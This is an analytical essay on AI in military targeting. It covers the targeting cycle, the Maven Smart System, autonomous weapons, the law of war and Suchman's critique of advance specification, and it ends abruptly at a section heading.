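# Assumptions about autonomy, targeting and human control in military AI

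## How a strike is decided and where AI enters

Military targeting is the process by which armed forces choose what to attack, decide how to attack it and judge the result. Artificial intelligence (AI) is now used in most of that process. Software picks out vehicles and buildings in drone video, merges reports from many sensors on one map, ranks possible targets, suggests which aircraft or missile to send and, in some weapons, steers the munition during its last seconds of flight. Some weapons, once someone has switched them on, select and attack targets without further human action.

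The running example is the Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir built for the US Department of Defense. It is a decision-support system, software that gathers data and proposes targets or courses of action but formally leaves the decision to a person.

### The targeting cycle

Armed forces describe targeting as a cycle because the result of one strike affects the choice of the next. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the most senior officers of the US armed forces, divide it into six phases: the commander's objectives, target development and prioritization, capabilities analysis, the commander's decision and assignment of forces, mission planning and execution, and assessment. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) condenses several national versions into four phases: setting aims, identifying and listing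 targets, carrying out the mission, and assessing the attack. In practice the phases overlap, and staff often go back a step.

What staff ask of software depends heavily on how much time they have. The US Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* (2021) separates deliberate targeting, for targets that planners know about early enough to include in a plan, from dynamic targeting, for those that emerge too late or whose status changes. Even a fixed structure such as a bridge becomes an urgent target if enemy troops are about to cross it sooner than expected.

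Deliberate targeting starts with the commander's aim. Analysts study a system, such as an air defence network, and work out which parts it depends on. Intelligence agencies check the evidence behind each candidate target, and staff then check that striking it would still serve the aim and comply with the law. Each candidate goes onto one of three lists: targets that forces may attack, restricted targets that need special permission, and a no-strike list of protected places such as hospitals and religious buildings. Staff rank the targets by priority, and the overall commander approves the ranking in whole or in part. Planners then match aircraft and weapons to targets and issue a daily order. Most such planning takes three to four days, so an air headquarters usually has about five orders at different stages at once.

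AI is used in this slower process mainly for sorting and drafting. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that commanders can have Maven generate lists of targets by type (radar stations, missile batteries, senior commanders) and rank them by strategic importance. Maven also identifies the unit best placed to strike a target and drafts a course of action, including the direction of attack and the munition. This kind of ranking depends on the accuracy of the underlying records, which analysts still have to check.

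Dynamic targeting has six steps, which officers call the "kill chain": find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The process might begin when a drone films a truck that may be carrying a missile launcher.

- Find: image-recognition software scans the video and draws a box around the truck, and an analyst decides whether it deserves a closer look.
- Fix: staff point other sensors at the truck to confirm what it is and exactly where it is. Data-fusion software puts radar returns, intercepted signals and satellite images of the same spot on one map.
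- Track: sensors keep the truck in view. If they lose it, the staff have to fix it again, and perhaps find it again.
- Target: staff check the no-strike list and the rules of engagement (the orders that set out when forces may fire), estimate the harm to civilians, choose a weapon and obtain approval. This can be the longest step. Software shortens it by ranking the aircraft and missiles within reach.
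- Engage: someone confirms that the truck is hostile and orders the attack. Terminal guidance, meaning software on board the munition, may then follow the truck during the final approach.
- Assess: sensors record the result. Klare reports that Maven can review damage reports and produce a new target list within minutes.

The Air Force treats the two kinds of targeting as differing only in timing. It warns that a shorter cycle brings more risk because staff have less time to coordinate and to choose the right weapon. It also warns that people caught up in the daily routine can slip into "blind target servicing", striking targets without regard to strategy. These warnings are about hurried people in general. One of the main disagreements about military AI is whether software relieves the hurry or adds to it.

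### The Maven Smart System

The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017 because its drones recorded far more video than its analysts could watch. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir took its place. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, gives the fullest public description of the resulting system. "Maven" is the whole programme, including the models that recognise objects in images. The Maven Smart System is the Palantir software in which users see and act on what those models detect. Aalok Mehta, who directs an AI centre at CSIS, described the software to Al-Monitor (2026) as "essentially an overlay" on existing data sources. In 2024 the version at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 such sources.

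A user looks at a map or live video feed with yellow boxes marking possible targets. The user selects a box, compares the available aircraft or missiles by time to strike, distance and fuel, orders the strike, and watches the effect on the same screen. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that this work used to take eight or nine separate systems, and people moved detections from one to another.

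The yellow boxes come from image classifiers, which are mathematical functions with millions of adjustable numbers. People first label a large collection of pictures by hand as truck, launcher or person. A training program runs each picture through the function, compares the output with the human label and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error. After many rounds, the function can give a new picture a score for each category, and the display shows a box when a score passes a threshold. With a lower threshold, the display marks more of the real launchers but also marks more trucks as launchers by mistake. The score measures resemblance to the training pictures, so it may be unreliable where the scene looks different from them.

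Small problems can disrupt the software that identifies objects in video. In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026), Katrina Manson, a reporter who wrote a history of Project Maven, said that the first models US forces tried in Somalia judged each video frame separately. The boxes marking detected objects flickered on and off, and analysts soon stopped using them. In later work on recognising Chinese warships from small drone boats, spray on the lens could make the software lose track of a ship.

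Language models came later. They learn from large amounts of text by predicting what comes next, and can then answer typed questions, summarise reports and draft plans. Sean Batir, a former technology chief of Maven, told Manson that they can also take in thousands of detections from the image classifiers and find patterns over time. CSIS relates that one unnamed official credited them with a fivefold gain in targeting speed, on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition. Anthropic's Claude was the first language model in the system. After a dispute in 2026 over limits on Claude's military use, the Pentagon moved to exclude Anthropic and turned to its competitors.

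Use of Maven has grown quickly. A senior Pentagon official quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) put the number of users at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September, after a campaign against Iran in which US forces used it to help strike 13,000 targets in 38 days. In October the Marine Corps opened it to all its commands, including the reserves, according to *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026). The US Army has been preparing a standard eight-hour course for operators.

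Supporters most often cite a figure from exercises in 2023 and 2024, in which a targeting cell of about 20 people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven, matched the performance of a cell that had more than 2,000 staff during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. This is a large saving in labour, but it was achieved in exercises, and the figure does not measure how many of the targets were correct.

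### Autonomous weapons and the three "loops"

In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, after activation, applies force when its sensors detect something that fits a general "target profile". The profile might be the shape, heat signature or speed of a type of military vehicle. The user therefore does not know in advance exactly what the weapon will strike, or when or where. Such a weapon does not need AI. Mines meet the definition, as do some guns that defend ships against missiles and some "loitering" munitions, which circle over an area in search of a target.

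Terminal guidance alone does not make a weapon autonomous in this sense, because a person may still select the target, as when an operator picks out a truck and the missile follows it. A munition selects its own target when an operator sends it to search ten square kilometres for anything that looks like a launcher.

Blanchard and Bruun distinguish autonomous weapons, which operate only while forces are carrying out a mission, from decision-support systems, which can shape every phase of the cycle. A false identification by an autonomous weapon can kill someone directly, while the same error in a decision-support system does harm only if a person acts on it. They add that this difference can shrink in practice, since a person who approves every recommendation adds little to the process.

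Diplomats and engineers use three phrases to describe the human role. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, explained them to the states that discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva in its *Presentation at the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2015). A person is "in the loop" when the machine waits for approval before it continues, and "on the loop" when the machine acts by itself but the person can stop it. When nobody can intervene, people are "out of the loop". The same weapon can move between these arrangements during a mission, which Boulanin (2016), in *Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems*, calls "sliding autonomy".

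Maven keeps a person "in the loop" in this vocabulary because a commander makes the final decision to strike, but the phrase covers only that last step. Manson found that Maven's developers counted six points where humans took part in the process leading to a strike. Computers were replacing humans at three of those points, and at a fourth the human had become a supervisor.

### Three legal rules

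Every attack has to meet three rules of the law of war, whatever technology the attacker uses.

Distinction requires attackers to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. An object counts as a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and if destroying or capturing it would bring a definite military advantage at the time. The Air Force gives the example of a house, which is normally a civilian object but can become a lawful target if the enemy uses it as a command post. A picture of the roof would not show whether the enemy was using the house this way.

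Proportionality applies once the target is lawful. It forbids an attack when the expected harm to civilians is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. When an armoured vehicle is parked at a school, the commander has to weigh what destroying it would achieve against the likely deaths and damage, and may have to use a smaller weapon or hold fire. There is no agreed formula for weighing them.

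Precautions in attack are the practical steps for applying the other two rules. Article 57 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose means and methods that keep civilian harm low, and to call the attack off if the target turns out not to be military or the harm would be excessive. "Feasible" is hard to define, and a tool that lets staff check more sources in the same time arguably raises the legal standard they must meet.

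The ICRC holds that these rules call for human judgement about the particular situation, and that nobody can hand this judgement over to a machine. Someone using a decision-support system can make it shortly before the strike. A commander using an autonomous weapon has to make it at activation, for every strike the weapon might carry out anywhere in the area while it is active.

### Five assumptions

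The case for military AI rests on five assumptions. Each has a serious reason behind it.

1. Autonomy is a property of the machine that can be set to a level. Some weapons do have such a setting: a ship's crew can put certain defensive guns into a mode in which they fire by themselves. Whether someone can still stop a machine also makes a real difference when it goes wrong. And anyone who buys, tests or bans weapons needs a feature that they can check before the fighting starts.

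2. Combat situations can be specified well enough in advance for a procedure to handle them. Armed forces already write such specifications, in rules of engagement and no-strike lists, and they do so with lawyers present and more time than anyone has under fire. Missile defence is the best case for this view. By 2015, according to CNAS, at least 30 countries had defensive systems with autonomous modes under human supervision, and weapons of this type had been in use for decades.

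3. More data and faster processing make targeting more accurate. People make mistakes about things that they had no time to look at. An executive of the satellite company Maxar told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to go through a single day of its images. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who led Project Maven, recalled that before this technology analysts spent 97 percent of their time collecting data and 3 percent analysing it. The ICRC, often a critic of military AI, accepts that well-designed decision support may help to reduce harm to civilians.

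4. A person who approves a strike controls it. The approver can refuse, may know something that the software lacks, and can answer for the decision before a superior or a court. Some of Maven's supporters add that the system tags every piece of data, which should make it easier to trace afterwards who relied on what.

5. Faster decisions bring advantage, and rivals leave no choice but to seek them. Launchers move, and incoming missiles arrive within seconds. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in March 2026 that AI helped leaders make "smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react", in words that Klare reports. An opponent who can jam radio links also gives commanders a reason to want weapons that work without them. A country that holds back cannot be sure that others will do the same.

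The assumptions support one another. For example, if approval does not amount to control, then speed has greater drawbacks than it appears to, and a commander who relies on specifications written in advance is less likely to catch a case they do not fit.

### Kinds of evidence

Several kinds of evidence are relevant to these five assumptions, but none can settle all of them. Conceptual argument can show that "autonomy" or "control" means less than its users suppose, or something different, but it cannot establish how often anything happens. Performance tests measure how often software identifies objects correctly under known conditions. Casualty records measure something closer to what people care about, but they do not separate the effect of the software from those of the weapons, the orders and the terrain.

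Experiments can isolate how people respond to a machine's advice, but usually only in simulated decisions. Surveys record what people believe or prefer, which may differ from what they would do. Observers and insiders describe real targeting offices, but much of the work there is secret, and many of those describing it have careers or causes to protect. Investigations examine a single strike in detail, as with the American missile that hit a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026. They tend to begin with a failure, so they are a poor guide to how common failures are. What defence ministries and computing researchers have written, funded and refused to build mostly shows what they believed and how far they were willing to act on it.

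## Plans and situated action: can combat be specified in advance?

Officers write rules of engagement, no-strike lists and target profiles before the events they apply to. The second of the five assumptions is that such specifications can be good enough for a procedure to handle what then happens. The best-known argument against this assumption came from a study of people using a photocopier.

### The photocopier study

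Lucy Suchman, a doctoral student in anthropology, arrived at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto in 1979. Xerox had launched a large copier with many functions. In *Readings and Responses* (2006), Suchman recalls an advertisement in which a figure in a white lab coat told customers that they only had to press the green button. Customers complained that the machine was too complicated. Suchman spent about 20 hours watching people struggle with it in offices and was as confused as they were. Her colleagues built an "expert help system", a program that guided users through each job on a screen. Suchman's thesis, *Plans and Situated Actions* (1985), which became a book in 1987, examined how people used the system.

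The help system rested on what Suchman called the planning model, which was then the usual view of action in AI research. On this view, a person who acts on purpose has a plan and carries it out, so anyone who wants to understand the action has to identify the plan. The program worked like this:

1. The user answered questions on the screen about the original document and the copies required.
2. The program treated the answers as a statement of the user's goal and looked up a plan for reaching it.
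3. It displayed the plan a few instructions at a time. The last instruction on each display called for something that the copier's sensors could detect, such as closing a cover.
4. When the sensors detected that change, the program assumed that the user had followed everything on the display, and it showed the next instructions.

This often worked well. After each change, the program started from the last step of the procedure and worked backwards to find any condition the user had not yet met. People who repeated a job therefore did not have to read instructions they had already followed. The program seemed to be keeping track of users, but it had no record of what they had done and could not detect whether there was a document on the glass.

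Suchman filmed people using the system for the first time. Some worked in pairs, which helped because people doing a job together tell each other what they think is going on. She set out the transcripts in four columns. The outer columns held what the users said and did that the machine didn't register, and the designers' reason for each of the machine's responses. The middle columns held the few actions the sensors detected, and what the machine showed the users.

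In one of these sessions, the users wanted four copies of a document with three loose pages. The copier's feeder took all the pages at once, but they believed pages went in one at a time, as on older machines.

| What the users said and did, undetected | What the sensors detected | What the machine did | The designers' reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| They put in page one and apparently did not read the instruction to load every page | A document in the feeder | Displayed the Start button | The whole document is loaded |
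| They looked for the button and found it on the screen | Someone selected Start | Made four copies of page one and displayed a message that the copies were ready | The job is complete |
| One user asked whether it had made "four of the first", checked the display and was satisfied | Someone removed the original | Displayed an instruction to collect the copies | The user is clearing the machine |
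| She asked whether the display told them to put the next page in yet, and put it in | A document in the feeder | Displayed an instruction to remove the original | An original is still in the feeder |

The user took this last instruction as confirmation because she had taken out page one. She waited for the machine to copy page two, but the program could not continue until she removed that page. The mistake had happened several steps earlier, and every response since had seemed to show that all was well. A bystander who knew the copier would have noticed the problem as soon as the user asked about "four of the first".

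Suchman acknowledged that engineers could have prevented this particular failure by making the program check for more than one page. Her more general point was that the program worked because it ignored the details of each user's situation, so the same instructions could serve everyone, and that it failed for the same reason.

### What the study concluded about plans

Suchman concluded that plans orient action but "neither determine the actual course of situated action, nor adequately reconstruct it". She used "situated action" to mean action that people work out in response to the circumstances they meet, using plans as one resource among others.

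Suchman's thesis opens by comparing two navigators. A European navigator charts a course and spends the voyage correcting departures from it. A navigator from Truk, a group of Pacific islands, starts with a destination and steers by the wind, waves and stars. He can point to the destination at any moment but cannot describe his course. Suchman argued that all action, including the European's, is fundamentally like the Trukese navigator's, because a charted course does not specify how to handle each wave.

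Suchman argues in *Plans and Situated Actions* that a plan is more like a map than a working model of an action. A map can leave out most of the terrain because the traveller can see it, but the traveller still has to work out which hill is the one on the map. Similarly, a vague plan is often good as long as whoever uses it can look around.

### Vera and Simon's reply

The psychologist Alonso Vera and Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, disagreed. In *Situated Action* (1993), which the Pentagon's research agency DARPA and the US Navy helped fund, they argued that a computer program can model situated action. Such a program stores symbols, which are patterns that stand for things in the world, and uses them to connect what it senses with what it does.

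The main example was a driver on a bend. An experienced driver turns the wheel without thinking about it, and admirers of situated action took this as evidence that no internal plan or representation was involved. Vera and Simon replied that the driver's brain still has to convert a complicated visual scene into something like "the road curves left" and link it to "turn left", but the driver is unaware of these steps. The rule does not have to list every exception, because other rules can direct attention, for instance to the branch to follow where the road forks.

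Vera and Simon also thought Suchman's idea of plans was too narrow. Her book describes a canoeist who studies some rapids and plans a route, then abandons the plan once in the water and falls back on skill. They answered that a canoeist who expects to abandon the plan should stay on the bank. In their view, most plans are strategies for choosing each action based on current information, and a good plan for rapids includes ways to recover after drifting off course.

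This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks that plans have no effect on what people do. Suchman's book sometimes came close to that position, although Vera and Simon noted that it also allowed a plan to set the starting conditions for action. She responded in the same issue of the journal, in *Response to Vera and Simon's situated action* (1993). Her thesis already contained an answer to the point about strategies. A strategy has the form "if this happens, do that", so it works only when someone or something has recognised that "this" is happening. More rules can help with the recognition, but those rules have conditions too, so at some point someone or something still has to judge whether a description fits the actual situation.

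This leaves open whether a machine could recognise the situation correctly. In *Lucy Suchman in Conversation with Ana Gross* (Gross and Suchman, 2021), Suchman said that she had been careful not to make general claims about the essential nature of people and machines. Clancey, in a reply also called *Situated Action*, similarly denied that the situated view rules out symbolic models as a way of understanding people. The remaining dispute is over whether a description written beforehand can replace access to the situation itself, and military planners need an answer more than copier designers do.

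### Boyd's loop, Endsley's model and the closed world

In the 1980s, Suchman joined other computing researchers in criticising DARPA's Strategic Computing plan. She later applied her argument about situated action to military thought. *Imaginaries of omniscience* (Suchman, 2022) examined the ideas about knowledge and action behind the Pentagon's investment in AI.

The most influential of these ideas is the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act), which US Air Force colonel John Boyd developed from his experience as a fighter pilot. A pilot sees another aircraft, works out what it means, chooses a manoeuvre, carries it out and observes the result. Officers often draw this as a simple circle and conclude that whoever completes it faster will win, because the opponent is always reacting to a situation that has already changed.

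Boyd's own diagram was more complicated than the simple circle. He gave most weight to orientation, which includes a person's cultural traditions, previous experience and ways of analysing new information. Suchman cites the writer Chet Richards, who points out that Boyd expected most actions to follow directly from orientation, without a separate decision. Boyd also wanted a force to share an outlook so that junior officers could use their initiative and still serve the commander's purpose. His version is closer than the circle to Suchman's view of plans. But she objects that it shows people receiving information about an outside world through a mental model, as if the world already existed in a form they only had to perceive.

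Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, developed the standard account of situational awareness, which has three parts: perceiving one's surroundings, understanding what they mean, and projecting what will happen next. A radar operator might perceive a moving dot, understand it as an aircraft descending towards the ship, and project that it will be in range in two minutes. In a 1997 report that Suchman discusses, Endsley and colleagues presented this as a more detailed version of Boyd's first two steps. They suggested that experienced people compare a new situation with typical cases in memory, find the best match and apply a response they already know. The match does not have to be exact, so people can act quickly even in unfamiliar situations. Endsley and colleagues also anticipated weapons that could respond by themselves to "predefined classes of threats or situations".

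Both models came from air combat, where they make good sense because a cockpit has a known set of instruments and there is a limited number of aircraft types. Suchman worries that armed forces extended this way of thinking to much less orderly places. She borrows the term "closed world" from the historian Paul Edwards, who used it for the Cold War ambition to bring the whole globe under one computerised system of surveillance and control. In Operation Igloo White, during the Vietnam War, US forces scattered sensors along the Ho Chi Minh Trail and directed operations against North Vietnamese transport from a computer centre in Thailand. Edwards found a wide gap between official reports of success and the assessments of independent observers, including American soldiers.

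### Signal and noise

Suchman's central claim is that the military model treats ambiguity on the ground as noise around a stable signal. In engineering, noise such as radio static obscures a definite message, and a better receiver recovers more of that message. Robert Work, a former deputy defence secretary who co-chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, reasoned this way in 2021 when he said that AI could help ensure that "the commander's perceived reality equals actual reality", because people could no longer make sense of so much data.

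A better sensor may resolve some battlefield uncertainty, such as whether an object under a camouflage net is a missile launcher. The answer does not depend on who is looking. But a sharper picture of a rifle would not help soldiers much in judging a man who carries it to a village meeting. He may belong to an armed group, and a captured document might even prove it, but he may also be a guard, or a farmer in a district where most men carry rifles. What his rifle means depends on local custom and his relations with the other people there. It may also depend on what the soldiers do, since a violent raid can turn a neutral village hostile.

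Nobody knows how much of the uncertainty in war is of each kind. In a study that Work cited of almost a thousand engagements in Afghanistan, mistaken identification accounted for half of the cases where forces hit a non-combatant or other restricted target. He inferred that AI should reduce such errors by improving identification, but called this a hypothesis still to be proved. The figure as he gave it does not separate cases in which soldiers misread an object from those in which they saw a person clearly but misjudged who that person was. Better image recognition would help much more with misread objects.

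Suchman's article is also better evidence about official thinking than about daily practice. She told Gross that she had found no way to study the military by observation, largely because she could not get access, so she relied on documents and other people's research. She also argues that the desire for a closed world is a cause of the destructiveness of American interventions, but this is a historical claim that an analysis of how officials talk cannot establish.

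### What a rule about "hostile intent" leaves open

Suppose soldiers at a checkpoint may fire on a driver who shows hostile intent, which rules of engagement usually define as the threat of imminent force. To turn this into a procedure, a staff officer might choose criteria that sensors can measure, so that a car shows hostile intent if it comes within 100 metres at more than 40 kilometres an hour and does not slow down after a warning sign and a flare.

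A suicide bomber might meet these conditions, but so might a driver with worn brakes, someone taking a sick child to hospital, or a man who cannot read the sign and thinks the flare means he should hurry through. A bomber who has learned the conditions can avoid meeting them by driving up slowly. The officer can add an exception for medical emergencies, but then someone has to tell a real emergency from a staged one.

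The soldiers' own behaviour makes it harder still. If they fire a warning shot and the driver panics and accelerates, then under the procedure the extra speed counts as further evidence of hostility. The copier made a similar error when it treated page two as an original that someone had forgotten to remove. In both cases the sensor registers the physical event correctly, but the event is then misinterpreted.

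Suchman argues that behaviour alone never settles what someone intends, because descriptions of intent cover an indefinite range of possible actions and situations. People usually cope by checking. A soldier can wave, shout or shine a light and see whether a driver reacts. Such checks take time, and the two people must be able to notice and answer each other. The crew of a distant drone has no way to exchange signals with people on the ground, and a faster targeting cycle leaves less time to look for one.

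The rule is still useful. It directs the soldiers' attention to immediate danger, rules out shooting someone merely for looking suspicious, and gives investigators a standard to apply afterwards. Specifications are also easier to rely on as limits than as triggers. Software that blocks any strike within 500 metres of a listed hospital needs an up-to-date list, but it does not have to interpret what anyone inside is doing, and if it is too cautious, the force loses a target.

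The example also suggests why combat is easiest to specify in advance when the task is defence against missiles. Very few civilian objects fly towards a warship at twice the speed of sound, so speed and direction are almost enough to identify a threat. At a checkpoint, however, innocent and hostile drivers can produce the same measurements.

### Systems that learn, agents that replan and soldiers under orders

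Programmers wrote the copier's rules by hand. With an image classifier, nobody has to write down what makes something a truck, and the classifier can recognise trucks in positions that were not in its training pictures. For physical objects, this removes much of the difficulty Suchman identified.

Machine learning is less help in identifying hostile intent, because someone still has to label the examples. Records of past checkpoint shootings show whom the soldiers fired at, but often not what the driver meant to do. A classifier trained on those records would learn to predict when soldiers shoot. Suchman found a related problem in the Pentagon's plans to link the sensors and weapons of all the services in one network. The organisers held the exercises in bounded settings and designated the targets beforehand. In 2021, companies interested in preparing data for military AI asked what kind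 of data the work would involve. One official answer was that data labelling meant labelling data sets for training.

Language-model agents are a harder test for Suchman's argument. They use a language model to choose an action, look at the result and revise their plan, which is very close to what Vera and Simon meant by a strategy. An agent with a microphone and a camera would probably have caught the misunderstanding at the copier, because it would have picked up the question about "four of the first". Suchman told Gross in 2021 that nothing in AI or robotics had yet radically changed her argument, but that was before language models became part of Maven. Critics can no longer assume that a machine responds only to a few signals its designers chose.

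An agent still starts from an instruction given earlier, and instructions go out of date. Another pair of Suchman's users wanted two-sided copies of a bound document, which meant making a loose master copy first. Once they had made it, their original request still described their overall goal but no longer the next step, and the program told them to copy the bound document again. An order to stop the enemy from crossing a bridge can become outdated in the same way if the troops leave and refugees arrive. A capable agent might notice the change, but it would then have to judge what the commander would want now, because the order doesn't specify it.

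An agent that can revise its plan creates a problem of authority if, as the ICRC holds, the commander has to make the legal judgement at activation. The more freely the agent can revise its plan, the less the commander knows about what they have approved. Even if such an agent were very successful, its success would be a reason to trust the machine's judgement rather than evidence that combat can be specified in advance. Armed forces would have to test that judgement directly.

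Soldiers face the same limit, since doctrine and orders are also plans. Those at a checkpoint can deal with it better because they can see and hear the driver, ask questions, and answer for what they do. But an analyst watching silent video from another continent has little more access to the scene than software has. Suchman also worries that combat simulations and headsets such as the one Microsoft developed for the infantry may give soldiers a closed world to carry with them, and make them less open to what is actually around them.

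Conceptual argument therefore cannot show that a person would handle the gap between rule and situation better than a machine would. It can show that the gap exists, because no specification decides how it applies to a new case, but not how often the gap leads to a wrongful death. Suchman's films do not show how often this happens either, because she deliberately chose first-time users, whose difficulties exposed work that practised users do without noticing. Finding the rate takes trials and casualty records. Her argument implies that if the organisers of a trial decide beforehand which people on the range are enemies, the trial cannot measure how well a person or program works that out.

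## What "autonomy" means when said of a weapon

Nobody can specify combat completely in advance, so it matters how much armed forces leave to a machine once fighting starts. Officials often call this the machine's level of autonomy, as if autonomy were a quantity like range or top speed. This is the first of the five assumptions, and it appeals partly because philosophers, engineers and officers use the word "autonomy" in different ways.

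### Philosophers, engineers and officers

"Autonomy" comes from the Greek for self-government. In moral philosophy, it belongs to people who run their own lives, such as a patient who makes an informed choice about treatment without pressure. Wheeler argues in *Autonomy*, a handbook chapter on the ethics of AI, that a fully autonomous agent must be able to form its own plan for its life and revise it in light of experience. He builds on Margaret Boden, who thought autonomy came in degrees. In her view, an agent is more autonomous the more its own history has shaped its behaviour, the more that behaviour arises from within rather than from a designer's program, and the more the agent can reflect on and change it.

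Engineers use a much less demanding definition, calling a machine autonomous if it performs a task without further human input once someone has switched it on. A landmine meets this definition, although it would score close to zero on all of Boden's measures. Wheeler accordingly puts autonomous weapons and self-driving cars in a milder category of autonomy, for machines to which people hand over significant control in some area.

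In military command, autonomy is delegated authority. A lieutenant with orders to hold a bridge may decide where to place the machine guns without asking anyone. The commander sets the limits of this freedom and can take it back, and the lieutenant is accountable for how they use it. A machine can do some of the lieutenant's tasks but cannot be held accountable for the result.

People often shift from one meaning of "autonomy" to another. *Crossing the line*, a post on the blog Geographical Imaginations, reproduces remarks that Itzhar Jona of Israel Aerospace Industries made at a trade fair in Tel Aviv in 2014. He described a loitering munition as a drone that "thinks and decides for itself", and added that it could surprise an operator who was not clear about its logic. But a machine can surprise its operator simply because the operator doesn't understand its design, so the surprise doesn't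 show that the machine governs itself in the philosopher's sense.

### Ten levels and one gun

The best-known scale comes from Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who studied remotely controlled undersea vehicles in 1978. In the form that later engineers usually quote, it runs roughly as follows:

1. The person does everything.
2. The computer offers a full set of options.
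3. The computer narrows the options to a few.
4. The computer recommends one option.
5. The computer carries out its recommendation if the person approves.
6. The computer carries it out unless the person vetoes it within a set time.
7. The computer acts and then informs the person.
8. The computer acts and informs the person only if asked.
9. The computer acts and informs the person only if its program calls for it.
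10. The computer acts without involving the person at all.

The scale works well for a single decision. When Maven displays a few ways to strike a target and an officer picks one, the choice is at about level 3. But a weapon involves many decisions. Boulanin lists Goalkeeper, a Dutch gun system that protects ships against incoming missiles, among the weapons that can select and attack targets without direct human involvement. The table below shows roughly where the functions of a gun like this fall on the scale when the crew has put it into automatic mode.

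| Function | Who performs it | Nearest level |
|---|---|---|
| Switching to automatic mode and choosing the directions in which the gun may fire | The crew | 1 |
| Detecting and tracking objects | The radar and computer, which show the results to the crew | 7 |
| Opening fire | The computer, unless the crew stops it | 6 |
| Correcting the aim during a burst | The computer, too fast for anyone to intervene | 10 |
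| Returning to manual mode | The crew | 1 |

The average of these numbers is 5, which describes none of the functions. The individual numbers also don't show how much time a person has to object. A missile at twice the speed of sound covers ten kilometres in about 15 seconds, so a crew with a level 6 veto may have only a few seconds to notice that the computer has made a mistake. A planning program that waits an hour for objections could also be at level 6.

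The existence of the mode switch is the best evidence for the assumption that autonomy can be set. Moving it from "approve each shot" to "automatic" changes the function of opening fire from level 5 to level 6. But the switch does not set how much warning the crew gets, how well they know the system or how many friendly aircraft are nearby, all of which affect whether they could stop a wrong shot.

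### Criticism from defence research

Some of the sharpest criticism of levels of autonomy came from people who wanted the Pentagon to use more autonomy. The Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) reviewed many Pentagon-funded studies of levels and advised the department to abandon the idea. The report came from an advisory task force instructed to look for ways of using autonomy "more aggressively".

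They pointed out that a system can be at several levels of autonomy at once, because it performs many functions and its operators may delegate some and keep others. They also thought the levels had done practical harm, because developers had treated the scale as a roadmap and worked on the machine when they should have worked on how the machine and its operators would do the job together.

The Defense Science Board proposed that designers ask three questions instead:

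- Who performs each mental task, from the operator of a single vehicle up to the mission commander?
- How does this division of work change during the mission?
- What does an improvement in one respect cost in another?

For example, software that finds the best answer in the expected situation may be more brittle when something unexpected happens. The task force linked brittle designs to higher staffing costs and to deaths from friendly fire.

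The task force still used a kind of scale, describing autonomy as a continuum from complete human control to high-level supervision. It also said that human operators supervise all autonomous systems "at some level". This is less reassuring than it sounds, because if launching a munition counts as supervising it, the claim holds even for a munition that nobody can call back.

A year later, Bradshaw, Hoffman and two other specialists in human-machine teamwork took the criticism further in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (2013), rejecting the belief that autonomy is a single property. They separated self-sufficiency, the ability to manage a task alone, from self-directedness, freedom from outside control. NASA's early Mars rovers had more self-sufficiency than self-directedness, because a mistake would have been so serious that their engineers let them do less by themselves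 than they could. The opposite imbalance, more self-directedness than self-sufficiency, is more dangerous in a weapon. Sheridan and Verplank's scale does not reveal it, because a munition that recognises tanks well and one that recognises them badly can both be at level 10.

Three more of the myths bear on weapons:

- Autonomy is a "widget", a part that engineers can add to a vehicle. Bradshaw and colleagues describe it instead as something that people observe in the interaction of a machine, its task and its situation.
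- Autonomous systems are autonomous. A home thermostat manages alone because its task is so narrow, and it would fail outdoors in Antarctica. Even a Navy SEAL, who seems a model of independence, relies on a team and on the wider navy.
- Machines simply replace people. When designers automate one task, they change the work of everyone around it. A gunner who no longer aims has to monitor a computer, which takes different skills.

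The article argues from engineering examples and does not measure how often these mistakes cause accidents. Its point about substitution still matters for procurement. A navy cannot work out how many fewer sailors it will need by counting the tasks an automatic gun takes over, because the gun also creates new ones.

### Autonomy as an arrangement of people and machines

*Human–machine autonomies* (Weber and Suchman, 2016) traces the origins of the idea that a machine can be autonomous by itself through the philosophy behind AI, early cybernetics (the study of feedback and control) and later robots that react directly to their surroundings. According to the abstract, as printed by Geographical Imaginations, these fields challenged the Enlightenment picture of an individual who thinks and acts alone, but carried parts of it into the design of supposedly autonomous machines.

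Weber and Suchman drew on feminist studies of technology to propose an alternative view, in which autonomy and responsibility are products of particular arrangements of people and machines rather than something a person or machine has in isolation.

Suppose one crew uses the ship's gun in the open ocean under an empty sky, and another uses the same gun, with the same software and in the same mode, in a busy strait with airliners overhead, after a night of false alarms. The crew in the strait has much less chance of judging each target, so in practice it has handed more of that judgment over to the gun.

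The danger in this view is that if an action belongs to a whole arrangement, everyone in it can blame someone else. Weber and Suchman recognise this problem and ask for attention both to how closely people and machines act together and to which people are responsible. This is sensible, but a court would still need a way to decide between the programmer, the operator and the commander.

### Suchman's argument in Geneva

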